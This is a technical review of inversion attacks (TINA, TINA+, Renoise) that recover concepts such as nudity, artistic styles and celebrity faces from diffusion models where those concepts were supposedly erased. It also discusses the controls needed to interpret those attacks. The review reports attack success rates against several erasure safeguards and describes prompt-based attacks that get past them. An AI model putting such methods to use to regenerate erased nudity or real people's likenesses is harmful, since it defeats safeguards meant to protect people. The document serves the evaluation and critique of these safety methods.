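The same study reports that a single picture has many starting noises. To find them, the researchers begin with an unrelated COCO photograph and search for a latent that the decoder turns into that photograph. They then adjust this latent in 3,000 steps until the decoder produces the target picture instead, and invert the adjusted latent as before to get a starting noise. Latents found from different photographs decode to nearly the same picture, but each keeps traces of the photograph it started from.

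They did this for five pictures per concept, finding ten noises for each picture. The average cosine distance between noises for the same picture ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Reconstruction quality was a little lower than before, ranging from about 23 dB for Van Gogh to about 30 dB for nudity. For one picture of a garbage truck, they found 1,000 noises, all at least 0.56 apart, in a model from which ESD had supposedly erased garbage trucks.

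Retraining the model on individual noises would therefore not fix the problem, since there would always be more of them. This variety is weaker evidence of residual knowledge, because it enters through the decoder, before the denoising network has done anything, and none of the nine methods targets the decoder. The original model also gives much the same results.

The second experiment also exposes a weakness in the relative distance. For parachutes in the original model, the value was 2.17 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. For Van Gogh, it rose from 1.76 to 4.89, and ESD reached 6.57, well above the supposed maximum of 2.49. The second experiment used only a handful of pictures per concept, which may explain part of these differences. Still, a measure of the knowledge a model retains shouldn't change ninefold when the model and the concept stay the same.

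### Likely noise and typical noise

The strongest argument for treating a reconstruction as evidence of knowledge depends on the starting noise being typical. If the noise for a church is the sort that a random number generator might produce, the model could have drawn that church by chance, and the noise would only be selecting from images the weights can already produce.

Starting noise with a high likelihood doesn't always produce a good picture. The clearest counterexample, in the supplement, is the single most likely starting noise, an array of 16,384 zeros. Its negative log-likelihood is about 15,000, compared with about 23,200 for ordinary noise, but it produces a poor picture with the caption "cat".

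The reason is that likelihood here is a density, and the chance of landing in a region depends on its volume as well. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is heads every time, but nobody will ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with roughly 600 heads. For Gaussian noise with $d$ independent entries, the squared length has a known average and spread:

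$$\|z_T\|^2 \approx d \pm \sqrt{2d}$$

With $d = 16{,}384$, random arrays have a length of 128, give or take less than 1, while the zero array has a length of 0. The model was trained on almost nothing like the zero array, so there is no reason to expect the model to handle it well.

Rusanovsky and colleagues sensibly respond to this by comparing the NLL with that of random noise rather than using it as an absolute score. But the NLL still depends only on the latent's length. Rescaling the encoded latent of a church to a length of 128 makes its NLL exactly average, though the array is still plainly a picture of a church.

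The inverted noise in the study is atypical even when judged by length alone. The paper plots the distributions in only one case, nudity in a model erased with EraseDiff. There, random noise has an average NLL of 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91. Noise inverted from the nudity pictures averages 24,400 and noise from the COCO photographs 24,900, roughly 12 and 18 standard deviations above the random average. EraseDiff is an extreme case, but if the published distances are squared, noise from COCO photographs in the original model is still four or five standard deviations from the random average.

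A random number generator would almost never produce such noise arrays. The paper correctly claims that the noise is as likely as that of normal images, but the noise for normal images also comes from inversion, so the paper is comparing two sets of inverted images.

Inversion also tends to produce noise with a moderate likelihood, regardless of the image. The researchers generated an image from an extremely unlikely latent, with an NLL of about 80 million, then inverted it and got noise with an NLL of about 24,000. The reconstruction matched the image poorly, at 19.6 dB, so they argue for considering likelihood and quality together. This is reasonable, but neither measure captures how the latent's entries are arranged.

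### Image structure left in the noise

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, did check the arrangement. They generated images from random noise, inverted them and compared the recovered noise with the original. None of their models had had concepts erased.

In random noise, neighbouring entries are unrelated. The researchers measured departures from this by averaging the 20 strongest correlations within small patches. For SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, this average was 0.036 for random noise, 0.155 for inverted noise and 0.637 for the finished latents. For inverted noise, it was 0.498 in DeepFloyd IF, a generator that works directly on pixels, and only 0.045 in a model trained on faces. The rough outline of the object is visible in some of the inverted noise arrays.

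The traces are strongest where the picture is smooth, such as in sky or a plain wall. The inverted noise varies too little in these areas. In SDXL, its standard deviation there was 0.87, compared with 0.96 in detailed areas and 1 for true noise. Staniszewski and colleagues attribute this to the first few inversion steps, where the network's predictions are least accurate.

They also tested Renoise, the inversion method that Rusanovsky's group used. On SDXL, random noise scored 0.08, standard inversion 0.16 and Renoise 0.13 to 0.14, so Renoise removed roughly a quarter to a third of standard inversion's excess over random noise. Rusanovsky's group used a different model and more refinement rounds, so the excess left in their noise could be higher or lower.

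These traces affect what the model generates. When the researchers used inverted noise with a new prompt, the output resembled the old picture more and matched the new prompt less than when they used the true starting noise. For DeepFloyd IF, structural similarity to the old picture was 0.41 with inverted noise and 0.34 with the true noise.

To fix this, they propose replacing the first 4% of inversion steps with ordinary random noise. In DiT, a transformer-based generator, this reduced the correlation from 0.16 to 0.04, the same as for random noise, while the average reconstruction error rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. So noise can be no more correlated than random noise and still reproduce the picture. Visible structure is good evidence that the noise carries the image, but an evaluator can't rule that out just because no structure is visible.

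An erased model uses the same weights to rebuild any church, so with a deterministic sampler and an empty prompt, two outputs can differ only because their starting noise differs. The particular church therefore comes from the supplied picture, at least in the sense that the noise selects it. Whether the features that all churches share also come from the picture remains an open question.

### TINA

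Xiang and colleagues presented the first version of their attack, TINA (short for text-free inversion attack), at CVPR in 2026. The prompt is empty throughout, and the target pictures come from the original model. At each inversion step, the attack adjusts the latent $z_t$ to minimise the error in the exact inversion relation, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \big\|\,C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - z_t\,\big\|_2^2$$

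This loss is low when the latents lead back to the picture, whether or not they resemble noise. TINA+, the same group's later version, adds a term for the latents' energy.

TINA succeeded against every method that the researchers tried:

| Erased concept | Methods tested | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 71.1% (SalUn) | 97.9% (Forget-Me-Not) |
| Van Gogh's style | 8 | 44% (STEREO) | 80% (SPM) |
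| Tench | 5 | 68% (EraseDiff) | 78% (Scissorhands) |

For Van Gogh, the other six methods fell between 70% and 74%. Text-based attacks on STEREO succeeded at most 4% of the time for Van Gogh and 2% for tenches, while TINA reached 44% and 72%. Xiang and colleagues describe TINA as having the highest success rate against every defence, but for Van Gogh a text-based attack did better against two of them, SPM (88% to TINA's 80%) and AC (77% to 74%). They call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

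The conference paper doesn't list a success rate for the original model, but AdvUnlearn is a fair stand-in because its denoising network is unedited. It scored 70% for Van Gogh, so a result of 70% to 74% is about what an unedited network would get.

For nudity, TINA succeeded 78.9% of the time against AdvUnlearn (112 of 142 pictures) and more often against six of the other seven methods, including 97.9% against Forget-Me-Not (139 of 142). That difference is probably too large to be chance, and it would be strange for an edited network to retain more information about nudity than an intact one. The success rate must therefore depend on something other than how much of the concept is left, perhaps on how easily the attack can invert a given network.

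The precision of the inversion affects the success rate, even when the model's weights stay the same. On tenches in a model erased with ESD, TINA scored 46% with too few optimisation steps and 70% with the full number. EasyInv, another inversion method, scored 24% under the same empty prompt. More optimisation may have uncovered knowledge that a cruder probe missed, or it may have encoded more of the supplied image in the noise, and the success rate would rise in either case.

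Standard inversion with the concept's name in the prompt scored 30% on the same task. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the erasure counteracting the prompt. But Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions, and a classifier still recognised 78% of their tenches from an ESD model, the same share as from the original model. More likely, Renoise inverts more accurately or the two groups used different guidance strengths.

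Xiang and colleagues computed noise for tenches, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and plotted it with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. The four kinds of noise did not separate, but the activations they produced in the middle of the denoising network did. The researchers take this separation as confirmation that the erased knowledge is still there.

However, the activations are computed from the noise. If one fixed network processes all four sets with an empty prompt, it can't add information about which concept each array belongs to, so that information must already have been in the noise, in a form that t-SNE did not reveal. The noise came from four different ESD models, one per concept. If each set was also processed by its own model, the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models.

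The 44% against STEREO is probably the most informative result, because the edit made a difference in that case. The failed reconstructions kept the painting's composition but lost its brushwork. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. But STEREO may have made the network worse at fine texture in general, since texture is the first thing that a slightly inaccurate inversion loses. Inverting heavily textured paintings by other artists with the same model would help distinguish these two explanations.

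The researchers also tried TINA on PixArt, another transformer-based generator. Their main experiments on objects had used tenches, but PixArt can't generate a tench, so they erased parachutes with ESD instead and recovered those. A competent generator that can't generate a tench is close to the control that both studies lacked, though an imperfect one, because PixArt may have been trained on pictures of the fish without learning its name. Inverting a few tench pictures with the unedited PixArt would still have given a first idea of how well TINA works when there is little or nothing to recover.

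## The same reconstruction on an untrained network

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues extended their attack into TINA+ and added a control. They used a denoising network with the same design as Stable Diffusion's, but with random weights, to try to regenerate 50 Van Gogh targets and 50 pictures of Taylor Swift. This network had never learned what either looks like, so every detection is a false positive.

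| Inversion method | Van Gogh detected | Distance from target | Taylor Swift detected | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 0.212 | 86% | 0.164 |
| TINA | 60% | 0.181 | 88% | 0.140 |
| TINA with changed initialisation | 28% | 0.270 | 60% | 0.256 |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0.493 | 0% | 0.625 |

The distances come from DreamSim, a measure trained to agree with human judgments of similarity. A lower value means a closer match. TINA produced closer copies and more false alarms than plain inversion. When the network had random weights, 44 of TINA's 50 Taylor Swift pictures passed the identity detector.

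This undermines the conference paper's claim that a successful reconstruction is definitive proof of surviving knowledge. Xiang and colleagues now acknowledge that visual resemblance alone can't prove that knowledge survived, and they designed TINA+ to remove the false alarms.

### How a network that knows nothing returns a picture

The trained image decoder does the drawing, so the denoising network only has to hand back the latent it received. It can do this without any training, because a DDIM sampling step is the exact inversion relation solved for the cleaner latent:

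$$z_{t-1} = \frac{z_t - C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)}{C_1(t)}$$

If $z_t$ satisfies the inversion relation exactly, substituting it into the sampling step gives back $z_{t-1}$, whatever the network computes. The network's predictions must be the same in both directions, but they don't have to be good. TINA's optimisation reduces the error in this relation, so it makes the reconstruction more accurate on any network where a solution exists.

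An untrained network probably makes a solution easy to find. Plain inversion goes wrong when the network's prediction changes between one latent and the next, and a network with small random weights may hardly react to its input at all. In the extreme case its output is close to zero, and each inversion step only multiplies the latent by $C_1(t) = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t/\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}$. Over all the steps this gives

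$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_T}\;z_0$$

If $\bar{\alpha}_T$ is 0.005, the "starting noise" is the encoded picture with every entry shrunk to 7% of its size. The sampler enlarges it again and the decoder turns it into pixels. (Xiang and colleagues generate the final image with a different sampler from the one they invert, so in practice the match is only approximate.)

Their measurements fit this account. The latent's total size falls during inversion on the untrained network, whereas on the original model it rises, roughly as it would with added noise.

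For the third row of the table, the evaluator skips the first 10% of the inversion steps and instead mixes the clean latent with the corresponding amount of random noise. Xiang and colleagues do this because the earliest steps change the latent very little, so tiny numerical errors in those steps matter a lot. Staniszewski and colleagues proposed nearly the same fix for image structure in inverted noise.

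To reconstruct the image, the network has to remove that added noise, which an untrained network can't do. This would explain why the false alarms drop to 28% and 60%. The changed start therefore tests whether a network can clean up a slightly noisy picture, which a competent generator can do whether or not it was trained on images of Taylor Swift.

### The energy test

TINA+ also penalises latents that are too small. The test starts from the formula for adding noise to a clean latent. With $q = 1-\bar{\alpha}_t$ for the share of noise at step $t$, the formula is $z_t = \sqrt{1-q}\,z_0 + \sqrt{q}\,\epsilon$. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length of the result its energy, $S_t$. Multiplying out gives

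$$S_t = (1-q)\,\|z_0\|^2 + 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;z_0^{\top}\epsilon + q\,\|\epsilon\|^2$$

The entries of $\epsilon$ average zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The squared length of $\epsilon$ averages $D$, the number of entries. The expected energy is therefore

$$m_t = (1-q)\,\|z_0\|^2 + q\,D$$

The first term doesn't vary, because the picture is fixed. In the second, $z_0^{\top}\epsilon$ has variance $\|z_0\|^2$, and in the third, $\|\epsilon\|^2$ has variance $2D$. The two random terms are uncorrelated, since flipping the sign of $\epsilon$ reverses the second and leaves the third alone. Their variances add up to

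$$v_t = 2q^2 D + 4q(1-q)\,\|z_0\|^2$$

The score is the number of standard deviations between the observed energy and the expected energy:

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

The penalty applies only when the score falls below −10:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\,-r_t - 10)^2$$

TINA+ adds this to TINA's own loss with equal weight and minimises the sum at each step.

In this example, the latent has $D = 16{,}384$ entries and a clean energy $\|z_0\|^2$ of 12,000, and $q = 0.5$ at the chosen step. The values for the energy and $q$ are only illustrative.

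- The expected energy is 0.5 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 16,384 = 14,192.
- The variance is 2 × 0.25 × 16,384 + 4 × 0.25 × 12,000 = 20,192, so the standard deviation is about 142.
- A shrunken copy of the picture, with no noise in it, has an energy of 0.5 × 12,000 = 6,000. Its score is (6,000 − 14,192) / 142, or about −58.
- The penalty is (58 − 10)², or roughly 2,300.

A latent with 5% too little energy would score about −5 and incur no penalty. The limit of −10 corresponds to energy about 10% below the expected value, or entries about 5% too small. This limit leaves enough room for ordinary inversion errors, and the shrunken copy falls well below it.

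Xiang and colleagues set no upper limit on the noise's energy in TINA+ because the failure they had seen was a loss of energy. But the noise that Rusanovsky's group inverted from nudity pictures, in the model erased with EraseDiff, was about 12 standard deviations too large, and TINA+ would not have penalized it.

The tolerance also depends on $D$, the number of entries in the model's latents. At the end of inversion, ten standard deviations are about $10\sqrt{2/D}$ of the expected energy, or 11% for Stable Diffusion v1.4. SDXL's latents have four times as many entries, so the same limit allows a shortfall of only 5.5%. Staniszewski and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.87 in smooth areas and 0.96 in detailed areas of SDXL's inverted noise, which imply a shortfall of 8% to 24% if the entries average about zero. A fully trained model would then fail the test on pictures it had generated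 itself, so an evaluator would need to reset the limit for each model.

### Whether the penalty tests for knowledge

With the penalty, the false alarms on the untrained network fall to zero. On this network, the inversion relation pulls the latent towards a shrunken copy, while the penalty pulls it towards a larger size. The optimisation settles on a compromise that no longer satisfies the relation well, so sampling doesn't reproduce the picture. The drop to zero therefore doesn't mean that TINA+ worked as a test for knowledge and found none.

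The penalty seems to do nothing on a trained network. Xiang and colleagues plotted the energy for the original model, and the curves with and without the penalty nearly coincide. They present this as a strength, because the penalty doesn't disturb a valid inversion. But it also means TINA+ is practically the same attack on a trained model as TINA with the changed initialisation. If the erased models behave like the original (the plots don't include any), the penalty lowers the control's score and leaves the erased models' scores unchanged.

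The same attack without the penalty scored 28% and 60% on the control. These are arguably the right figures to compare with the erased models' scores.

It is also possible to construct a network that knows nothing and passes the energy test. Imagine a network that ignores its input and always outputs the same array $k$, which someone once drew from a random number generator. Inverting a picture with it gives

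$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;k$$

This is exactly what adding ordinary noise to the picture would give, so its energy is normal at every step. Sampling with the same network subtracts $k$ again and returns the picture perfectly. The changed initialisation would make the reconstruction somewhat worse, because it adds different noise that the network can't remove, but the energy penalty would never apply.

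So the energy test detects latents of the wrong size. An untrained network happens to produce them, presumably because its outputs are too small. An easy check would be to scale up the untrained network's outputs to the size of real noise and run TINA+ again. If the false alarms came back, we could infer little about knowledge from the zeros in the table.

Xiang and colleagues considered using the score to reject suspicious inversions afterwards, instead of building it into the optimisation. They decided against this because the attack would still return a recognisable picture, which looks bad as an example of a failure. For an evaluator, rejecting inversions afterwards seems more informative, because it would give separate counts of the pictures that came back and of those with plausible energy, which the built-in penalty mixes together.

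### TINA+ on erased models

| Erased concept | Models tested | Average success | Range | TINA+ on untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 91.74% | 73.73–100% | Not reported |
| Van Gogh's style | 8 | 66.8% | 46–74% | 0% |
| Church | 8 | 89.5% | 78–94% | Not reported |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 79.25% | 66–90% | Not reported |
| Parachute | 8 | 88.5% | 80–94% | Not reported |
| Tench | 8 | 75% | 64–82% | Not reported |

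For nudity, TINA+ did better than TINA against all eight methods. Against STEREO, for example, it succeeded 97.5% of the time and TINA 81%. Adding a constraint doesn't normally improve an attack, so something else must have changed. The changed initialisation may have helped. The test pictures may also differ, since the TINA+ percentages are consistent with a set of 118 pictures and the TINA percentages with a set of 142.

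AdvUnlearn shows the problem with treating the increase as evidence that the attack uncovered more knowledge. AdvUnlearn uses the original denoising network in both papers, yet its nudity score rose from 78.9% to 92.4%. The scores from the two versions of the attack are evidently on different scales.

TINA+ also fails to recover some knowledge that is certainly still in the model. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for odd prompts, brought back tenches in every case from the model erased with Forget-Me-Not, while TINA+ did so in 82% of cases. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

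Xiang and colleagues added three celebrities, erased with ESD and with STEREO:

| Identity | TINA+ against ESD | TINA+ against STEREO | Best text attack against STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| Elon Musk | 98% | 46% | 0% |
| Adam Lambert | 94% | 64% | 0% |

They conclude that STEREO blocks the text route but leaves the visual identity recoverable. This may be true, but retained knowledge isn't the obvious explanation for the gap between Taylor Swift and Elon Musk. TINA reproduced 88% of Swift's pictures using a network with random weights, so her pictures must be fairly easy to copy, or the detector must accept rough likenesses. No untrained results are available for the two men.

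On PixArt, the transformer-based generator, TINA+ recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 cases (84%) after ESD had reduced the success rate of ordinary prompting to 0%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the network design used in Stable Diffusion v1.4. However, the PixArt test had no untrained transformer for comparison, and such a network may not shrink latents the same way.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, an outside group, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), also ran the first version of TINA on three erased models and recorded success rates of 100% for cats and nudity and 75% for Van Gogh. They call TINA an oracle because it receives the exact picture it is meant to bring back, and they don't compare it directly with attacks that receive no picture.

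For the same three concepts, the original model passed their detectors at rates of 100%, 88% and 62%. If the attack measured knowledge, these results would mean that erasure had improved the model's knowledge of nudity and Van Gogh. The test sets for those two concepts contained only 17 and 16 pictures, so this could easily be chance, but it is at least what one would expect if much of what the detectors find comes from the input.

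#### The activation clusters

Xiang and colleagues repeated their cluster analysis with noise from TINA+, using 50 arrays for each of the four objects. The activations again formed clusters on the t-SNE map, but the noise didn't. They now say only that the result is consistent with residual representations, which is more reasonable than calling it confirmation.

The comparison between the two maps is still not quite fair. The noise map keeps every entry in its original position, so two churches on opposite sides of the frame look unrelated. For the activation map, the researchers averaged each feature over all positions, which removes the layout and makes two churches look more alike. Some of the separation could come from this averaging.

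The untrained network would have been useful here too. An evaluator could pass the same four sets of noise through it and average the activations in the same way. Any clusters would show only that the noise differs between concepts. If no clusters appeared, the original analysis would be better evidence that its clusters depend on training, but still not evidence that they depend on knowledge of churches in particular.

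### Correcting a success rate for its control

When an attack also succeeds on a control, an evaluator can subtract what the control would explain. Let $a$ be the success rate on the erased model and $c$ the rate on the control. Suppose that copying would return a share $c$ of the pictures anyway, and that residual knowledge recovers a share $p$ of the rest. Then $a = c + (1-c)\,p$, and solving for $p$ gives

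$$p = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

For ESD and Van Gogh, Xiang and colleagues reported a TINA success rate of 70%, and the untrained control scored 60%. Copying would explain 30 of 50 pictures. The attack recovered 5 of the other 20, so the corrected rate is 25%. The same calculation for all eight methods gives:

| Erasure method | TINA success rate for Van Gogh | Corrected for the 60% control |
|---|---|---|
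| ESD | 70% | 25% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 72% | 30% |
| AC | 74% | 35% |
| MACE | 72% | 30% |
| SPM | 80% | 50% |
| RECE | 74% | 35% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | 25% |
| STEREO | 44% | −40% |

These corrected figures assume that copying works equally well on the erased model and on the control. That assumption fails for STEREO. A network with random weights returned Van Gogh pictures more often than the STEREO model did, which makes the corrected share negative, and a share can't be negative. The random network may be easier to invert because it barely changes the latent, whereas a trained network reshapes it.

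AdvUnlearn's corrected rate is only 25%, even though its denoising network was never edited, so the corrected rate isn't the share of the knowledge that survived. The rate may be low partly because the style classifier rejects some good copies. The evaluator could measure this by encoding and decoding the 50 targets without the denoising network, then running the classifier on the results. Xiang and colleagues made such pictures to compute their distances, but they don't report a detection rate for them.

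With TINA, only ten percentage points, or five pictures out of 50, separate the untrained network from the unedited one in AdvUnlearn. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about nine points, so the test can hardly distinguish these two networks, let alone rank the erasure methods in between. Running the erased model and the untrained network on the same pictures, and counting those that only the erased model returns, would be more precise than comparing two averages.

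For TINA+, the control rate is zero, so the correction leaves the success rates unchanged. But 0 of 50 is compatible with a true rate above zero. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of $c$ for which 50 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$(1-c)^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 0.07$$

A false-alarm rate of 7% would lower the Van Gogh result for ESD from 60% to about 57%, so sampling error alone is a minor issue here.

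The choice of control matters more. Correcting for the 28% that the untrained network scored without the penalty lowers the Van Gogh average from 66.8% to 54% and the STEREO result from 46% to 25%. For Taylor Swift, the control rate is 60%, and the corrected figures are 90% for ESD and 85% for STEREO. These are still high, so the erased models seem to contribute something that an untrained network lacks.

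### Unfamiliar faces and competent networks

That contribution doesn't have to be knowledge of Taylor Swift. A trained generator has learned many other things, including how to remove noise, what skin looks like and where eyes usually go, and erasing Swift is supposed to leave all of them in place. The untrained control shows how much a network can copy without any knowledge, but it can't show what a trained generator would do with noise computed from the face of somebody it has never seen.

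The network would probably often return the face. The noise was computed from her picture and can specify the shape of her jaw and the distance between her eyes, so the network only has to turn the latent into a clean portrait. *M-ErasureBench* notes that image-editing tools use latent inversion widely, and it assumes that an inverted latent contains concept-related information. People edit photographs of themselves and their friends, whom the generator presumably never learned, so inversion would not be much use for this if it only worked on familiar faces.

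The energy penalty doesn't help with this problem, because a competent generator predicts noise of about the right size for nearly any natural picture. The latents would grow normally during inversion, and the penalty would stay inactive. TINA+ might then report residual knowledge of a person who was never in the training data.

The targets add to the difficulty because they all came from the original model. The erased models started as copies of that model and still share most of its behaviour, so they may rebuild its pictures more easily than real photographs, whatever the subject. The untrained network has no such advantage, so some of the gap between it and the erased models could come from using the original model's pictures as targets.

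An evaluator could test this without training a new model by having the original model generate 50 pictures of something unrelated to the erasure, such as teapots, and inverting them with both the erased model and the untrained one. If the gap between the two models were as large for teapots as for Taylor Swift, it would reflect general competence. Real photographs of her would also help, because the original model would not have made them. But neither test shows how a competent generator would reconstruct her face if it had never learned it. That would require a model trained on data that excludes her.

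## Control models trained without the concept

A generator that draws faces as well as Stable Diffusion but was never trained on pictures of Taylor Swift would be a stricter control than a network with random weights. If TINA+ produced her face from both this control and the erased model, a general ability to draw faces would be enough to produce it. If TINA+ produced her face only from the erased model, that model's weights would probably still contain it.

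An evaluator can retrain a large generator on filtered data, train small models with a class held out, use a generator from another domain, or invent a concept that no model has learned. The options that take fewer resources tend to give less convincing controls.

### Retraining on filtered data

The most direct approach is to remove the concept from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) did this for art in *Opt-In Art* to find out whether a generator has to train on paintings before it can learn a painter's style. Their generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, follows the architecture of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but they trained it exclusively on captioned photographs, about 9 million of them.

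Training took 11,432 hours on A100 GPUs, which is under 8% of the reported figure for Stable Diffusion v1.4 but still a lot for a control. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, includes retrained controls for two small datasets but omits results for ImageNet because training a generator from scratch would have cost too much. Leaving several concepts out of the same control would save money. Churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tenches are largely unrelated, so one retrained model could serve as the control for all four.

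Filtering out a concept is also difficult. Ren and colleagues first searched the captions for words related to art, which removed 4.7% of the pairs, then used CLIP to find pictures that resembled art-related terms, which removed another 16.7%. They checked 10,000 pictures before and after filtering and found that the share containing art had fallen from 3.15% to 0.71%. The filtering therefore discarded roughly a fifth of the data, most of it presumably free of art, but left about 65,000 pictures with some art in them, mainly sculptures, logos and installations.

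That may be clean enough for a style, but far fewer stray photographs could spoil the control for a celebrity. A caption filter misses any picture of Taylor Swift whose caption doesn't name her, and may also miss related pictures, such as those of tribute acts and waxworks. Captions can also leak information, for example by describing someone else as her lookalike.

Removing too much from a control model's training data is also a problem. Blank Canvas Diffusion would be too strict a control for a model with Van Gogh erased, because it was trained without paintings of any kind. The erased model is supposed to keep its knowledge of Monet and of brushwork in general. Some of the gap between the two models would come from this permitted knowledge, so the evaluator would overestimate how much knowledge of Van Gogh's style had survived.

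A pretrained text encoder may also leak the excluded concept into a control model. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so its embeddings may contain information about what paintings look like. Ren and colleagues replaced CLIP with BERT, a language model trained only on text, and trained their own image encoder and decoder on the filtered photographs. The text encoder probably matters much less when the prompt is empty.

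The control must also generate images about as well as the model it stands in for. On COCO photographs, Blank Canvas Diffusion has an FID (a measure of image quality, where lower is better) of 23.60, compared with 12.54 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. On its own test photographs, it scores better than Stable Diffusion, with 12.12 compared with 17.74. A failed reconstruction could therefore come from the difference in training data.

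It would be cleaner to train two generators with the same recipe, one with the concept and one without, and then erase the concept from the first. At the scale of Blank Canvas Diffusion, this would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of the compute used to train Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### Adding art to a generator that has none

Ren and colleagues compared the effect of a supplied picture on generators trained with and without art, though they didn't erase anything from either. They used StyleAligned, a method that transfers the style of a reference picture to a new image without changing the weights, and scored how closely the results matched the artist's paintings. The score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.22 on Blank Canvas Diffusion. They conclude that the method needs a generator that has already learned about art.

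This result is promising for evaluators, because a supplied-image method that works much less well on the control could reveal something about an erased model. But the two generators also differ in their text encoders and amount of training data, so training on art may not explain the whole gap. A score of 0.22 also does not necessarily mean that StyleAligned failed, since Stable Diffusion gets the same score when the prompt just names the artist.

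The researchers fine-tuned Blank Canvas Diffusion by adding a small set of weights and training them on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist. The style score rose to 0.34, and 76.2% of participants in a user study preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name.

A generator with almost no exposure to art learned styles from a few paintings, so an erased model's recovery of a concept doesn't alone show that any knowledge of it survived. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes restoring erased concepts with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of a subject. It makes the common argument that quick recovery is a sign that the underlying representations are largely intact. Faster recovery than in a concept-free control would be better evidence for that claim.

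Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had most influenced some of the outputs. For a Picasso-style image, the top five were all paintings from the small fine-tuning set. For images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top pictures were ordinary photographs. Even perfect filtering would therefore leave a generator with many of the visual elements of a style.

### Small models with data held out

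It is practical to train many small generators on different parts of the same dataset. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. For any picture, they could then compare models trained on it with models that weren't.

In one experiment, the left half of a picture was hidden and a model filled it in 5,000 times. The model's denoising error on each attempt was divided by the error of a second model that had not been trained on the picture, and the ten attempts with the lowest ratios were kept. This favoured completions on which the first model had an unusually low error over those on which any model would have a low error.

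Across 100 pictures, the selected completions were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on that picture. For one picture of a bird with 60% of its pixels hidden, the attack failed on a model that had not trained on it. The researchers conclude that the correct completions came from memorisation, not generalisation.

This is good evidence because the models trained with and without the picture should be about equally competent, but it covers only one picture. The control had trained on thousands of other birds, so the experiment can't show what a generator with no knowledge of birds would do. An evaluator could test that by leaving all birds out of the control's training data, but would then need a classifier to score the results, since any plausible bird would count.

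In the same paper, the researchers also used a model's denoising error to predict whether it had trained on a picture. This worked best at steps 50 to 300 of 1,000. They suspect that denoising is easy for any picture when there is less noise, and too hard when there is more. If the same is true of concepts, comparing denoising errors in this range might be more informative than comparing finished reconstructions.

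The control in *UNO* is a model retrained without any pictures of the forgotten class. The attack fine-tunes a model on 20 pictures of that class for 50 steps. *UNO* runs it on both the unlearned models and the control, then measures how often each one generates the class. After the attack, every unlearned model generated the class less often than the control on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more often than the control on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

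The CelebA result suggests that some information survived, but each figure comes from one run and 128 generated pictures, so sampling error alone can be four percentage points. The MNIST result is odder because a model that had learned a digit before erasure was apparently harder to teach that digit than one that had never learned it. The edit may have made the digit harder to relearn, but that wouldn't show that no information about it remained.

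*Conditional Distribution Modelling for Few-Shot Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a generator trained without some classes. When the researchers guided it with rough estimates of a held-out class, the outputs looked more like neighbouring classes from the training data. They then adjusted the guidance so that the frozen generator would reproduce a supplied picture of the held-out class.

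Like a control model trained without the concept, an erased model often draws a neighbouring concept when prompted and the erased concept after someone optimises the input. This change is therefore weak evidence that the erased model still has knowledge of the concept.

Results from all these small models may not transfer to Stable Diffusion. A generator trained on ten classes has few related pictures to draw on when approximating a missing class, while one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures can probably approximate a church from town halls and castles. Small controls may therefore underestimate how well a large model trained without the concept could produce it.

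### Generators from another domain

Generators trained on a different subject are easy to download. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on dog faces to invert and regenerate pictures of other subjects. They kept its weights frozen and measured the average pixel error on 1,000 test pictures. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the inverted noise of each new subject from that of dogs.

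| Supplied pictures | Reconstruction error | Accuracy in telling their noise from dog noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 97% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 99% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 100% |

The dog model reconstructed churches about as accurately as it reconstructed dogs. It works directly on pixels, so a separate image decoder can't have reconstructed the churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues didn't compare their erased models with a model trained without the concept, and Zhu's results suggest that such a model might have reconstructed the concept just as well.

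The comparison isn't exact, because Zhu and colleagues used plain DDIM inversion and measured pixel error without running a concept detector. A reconstruction can have a small pixel error and still lose the likeness, especially of a face. Still, reconstructing a church image probably doesn't require knowledge of churches, since a dog generator can do it.

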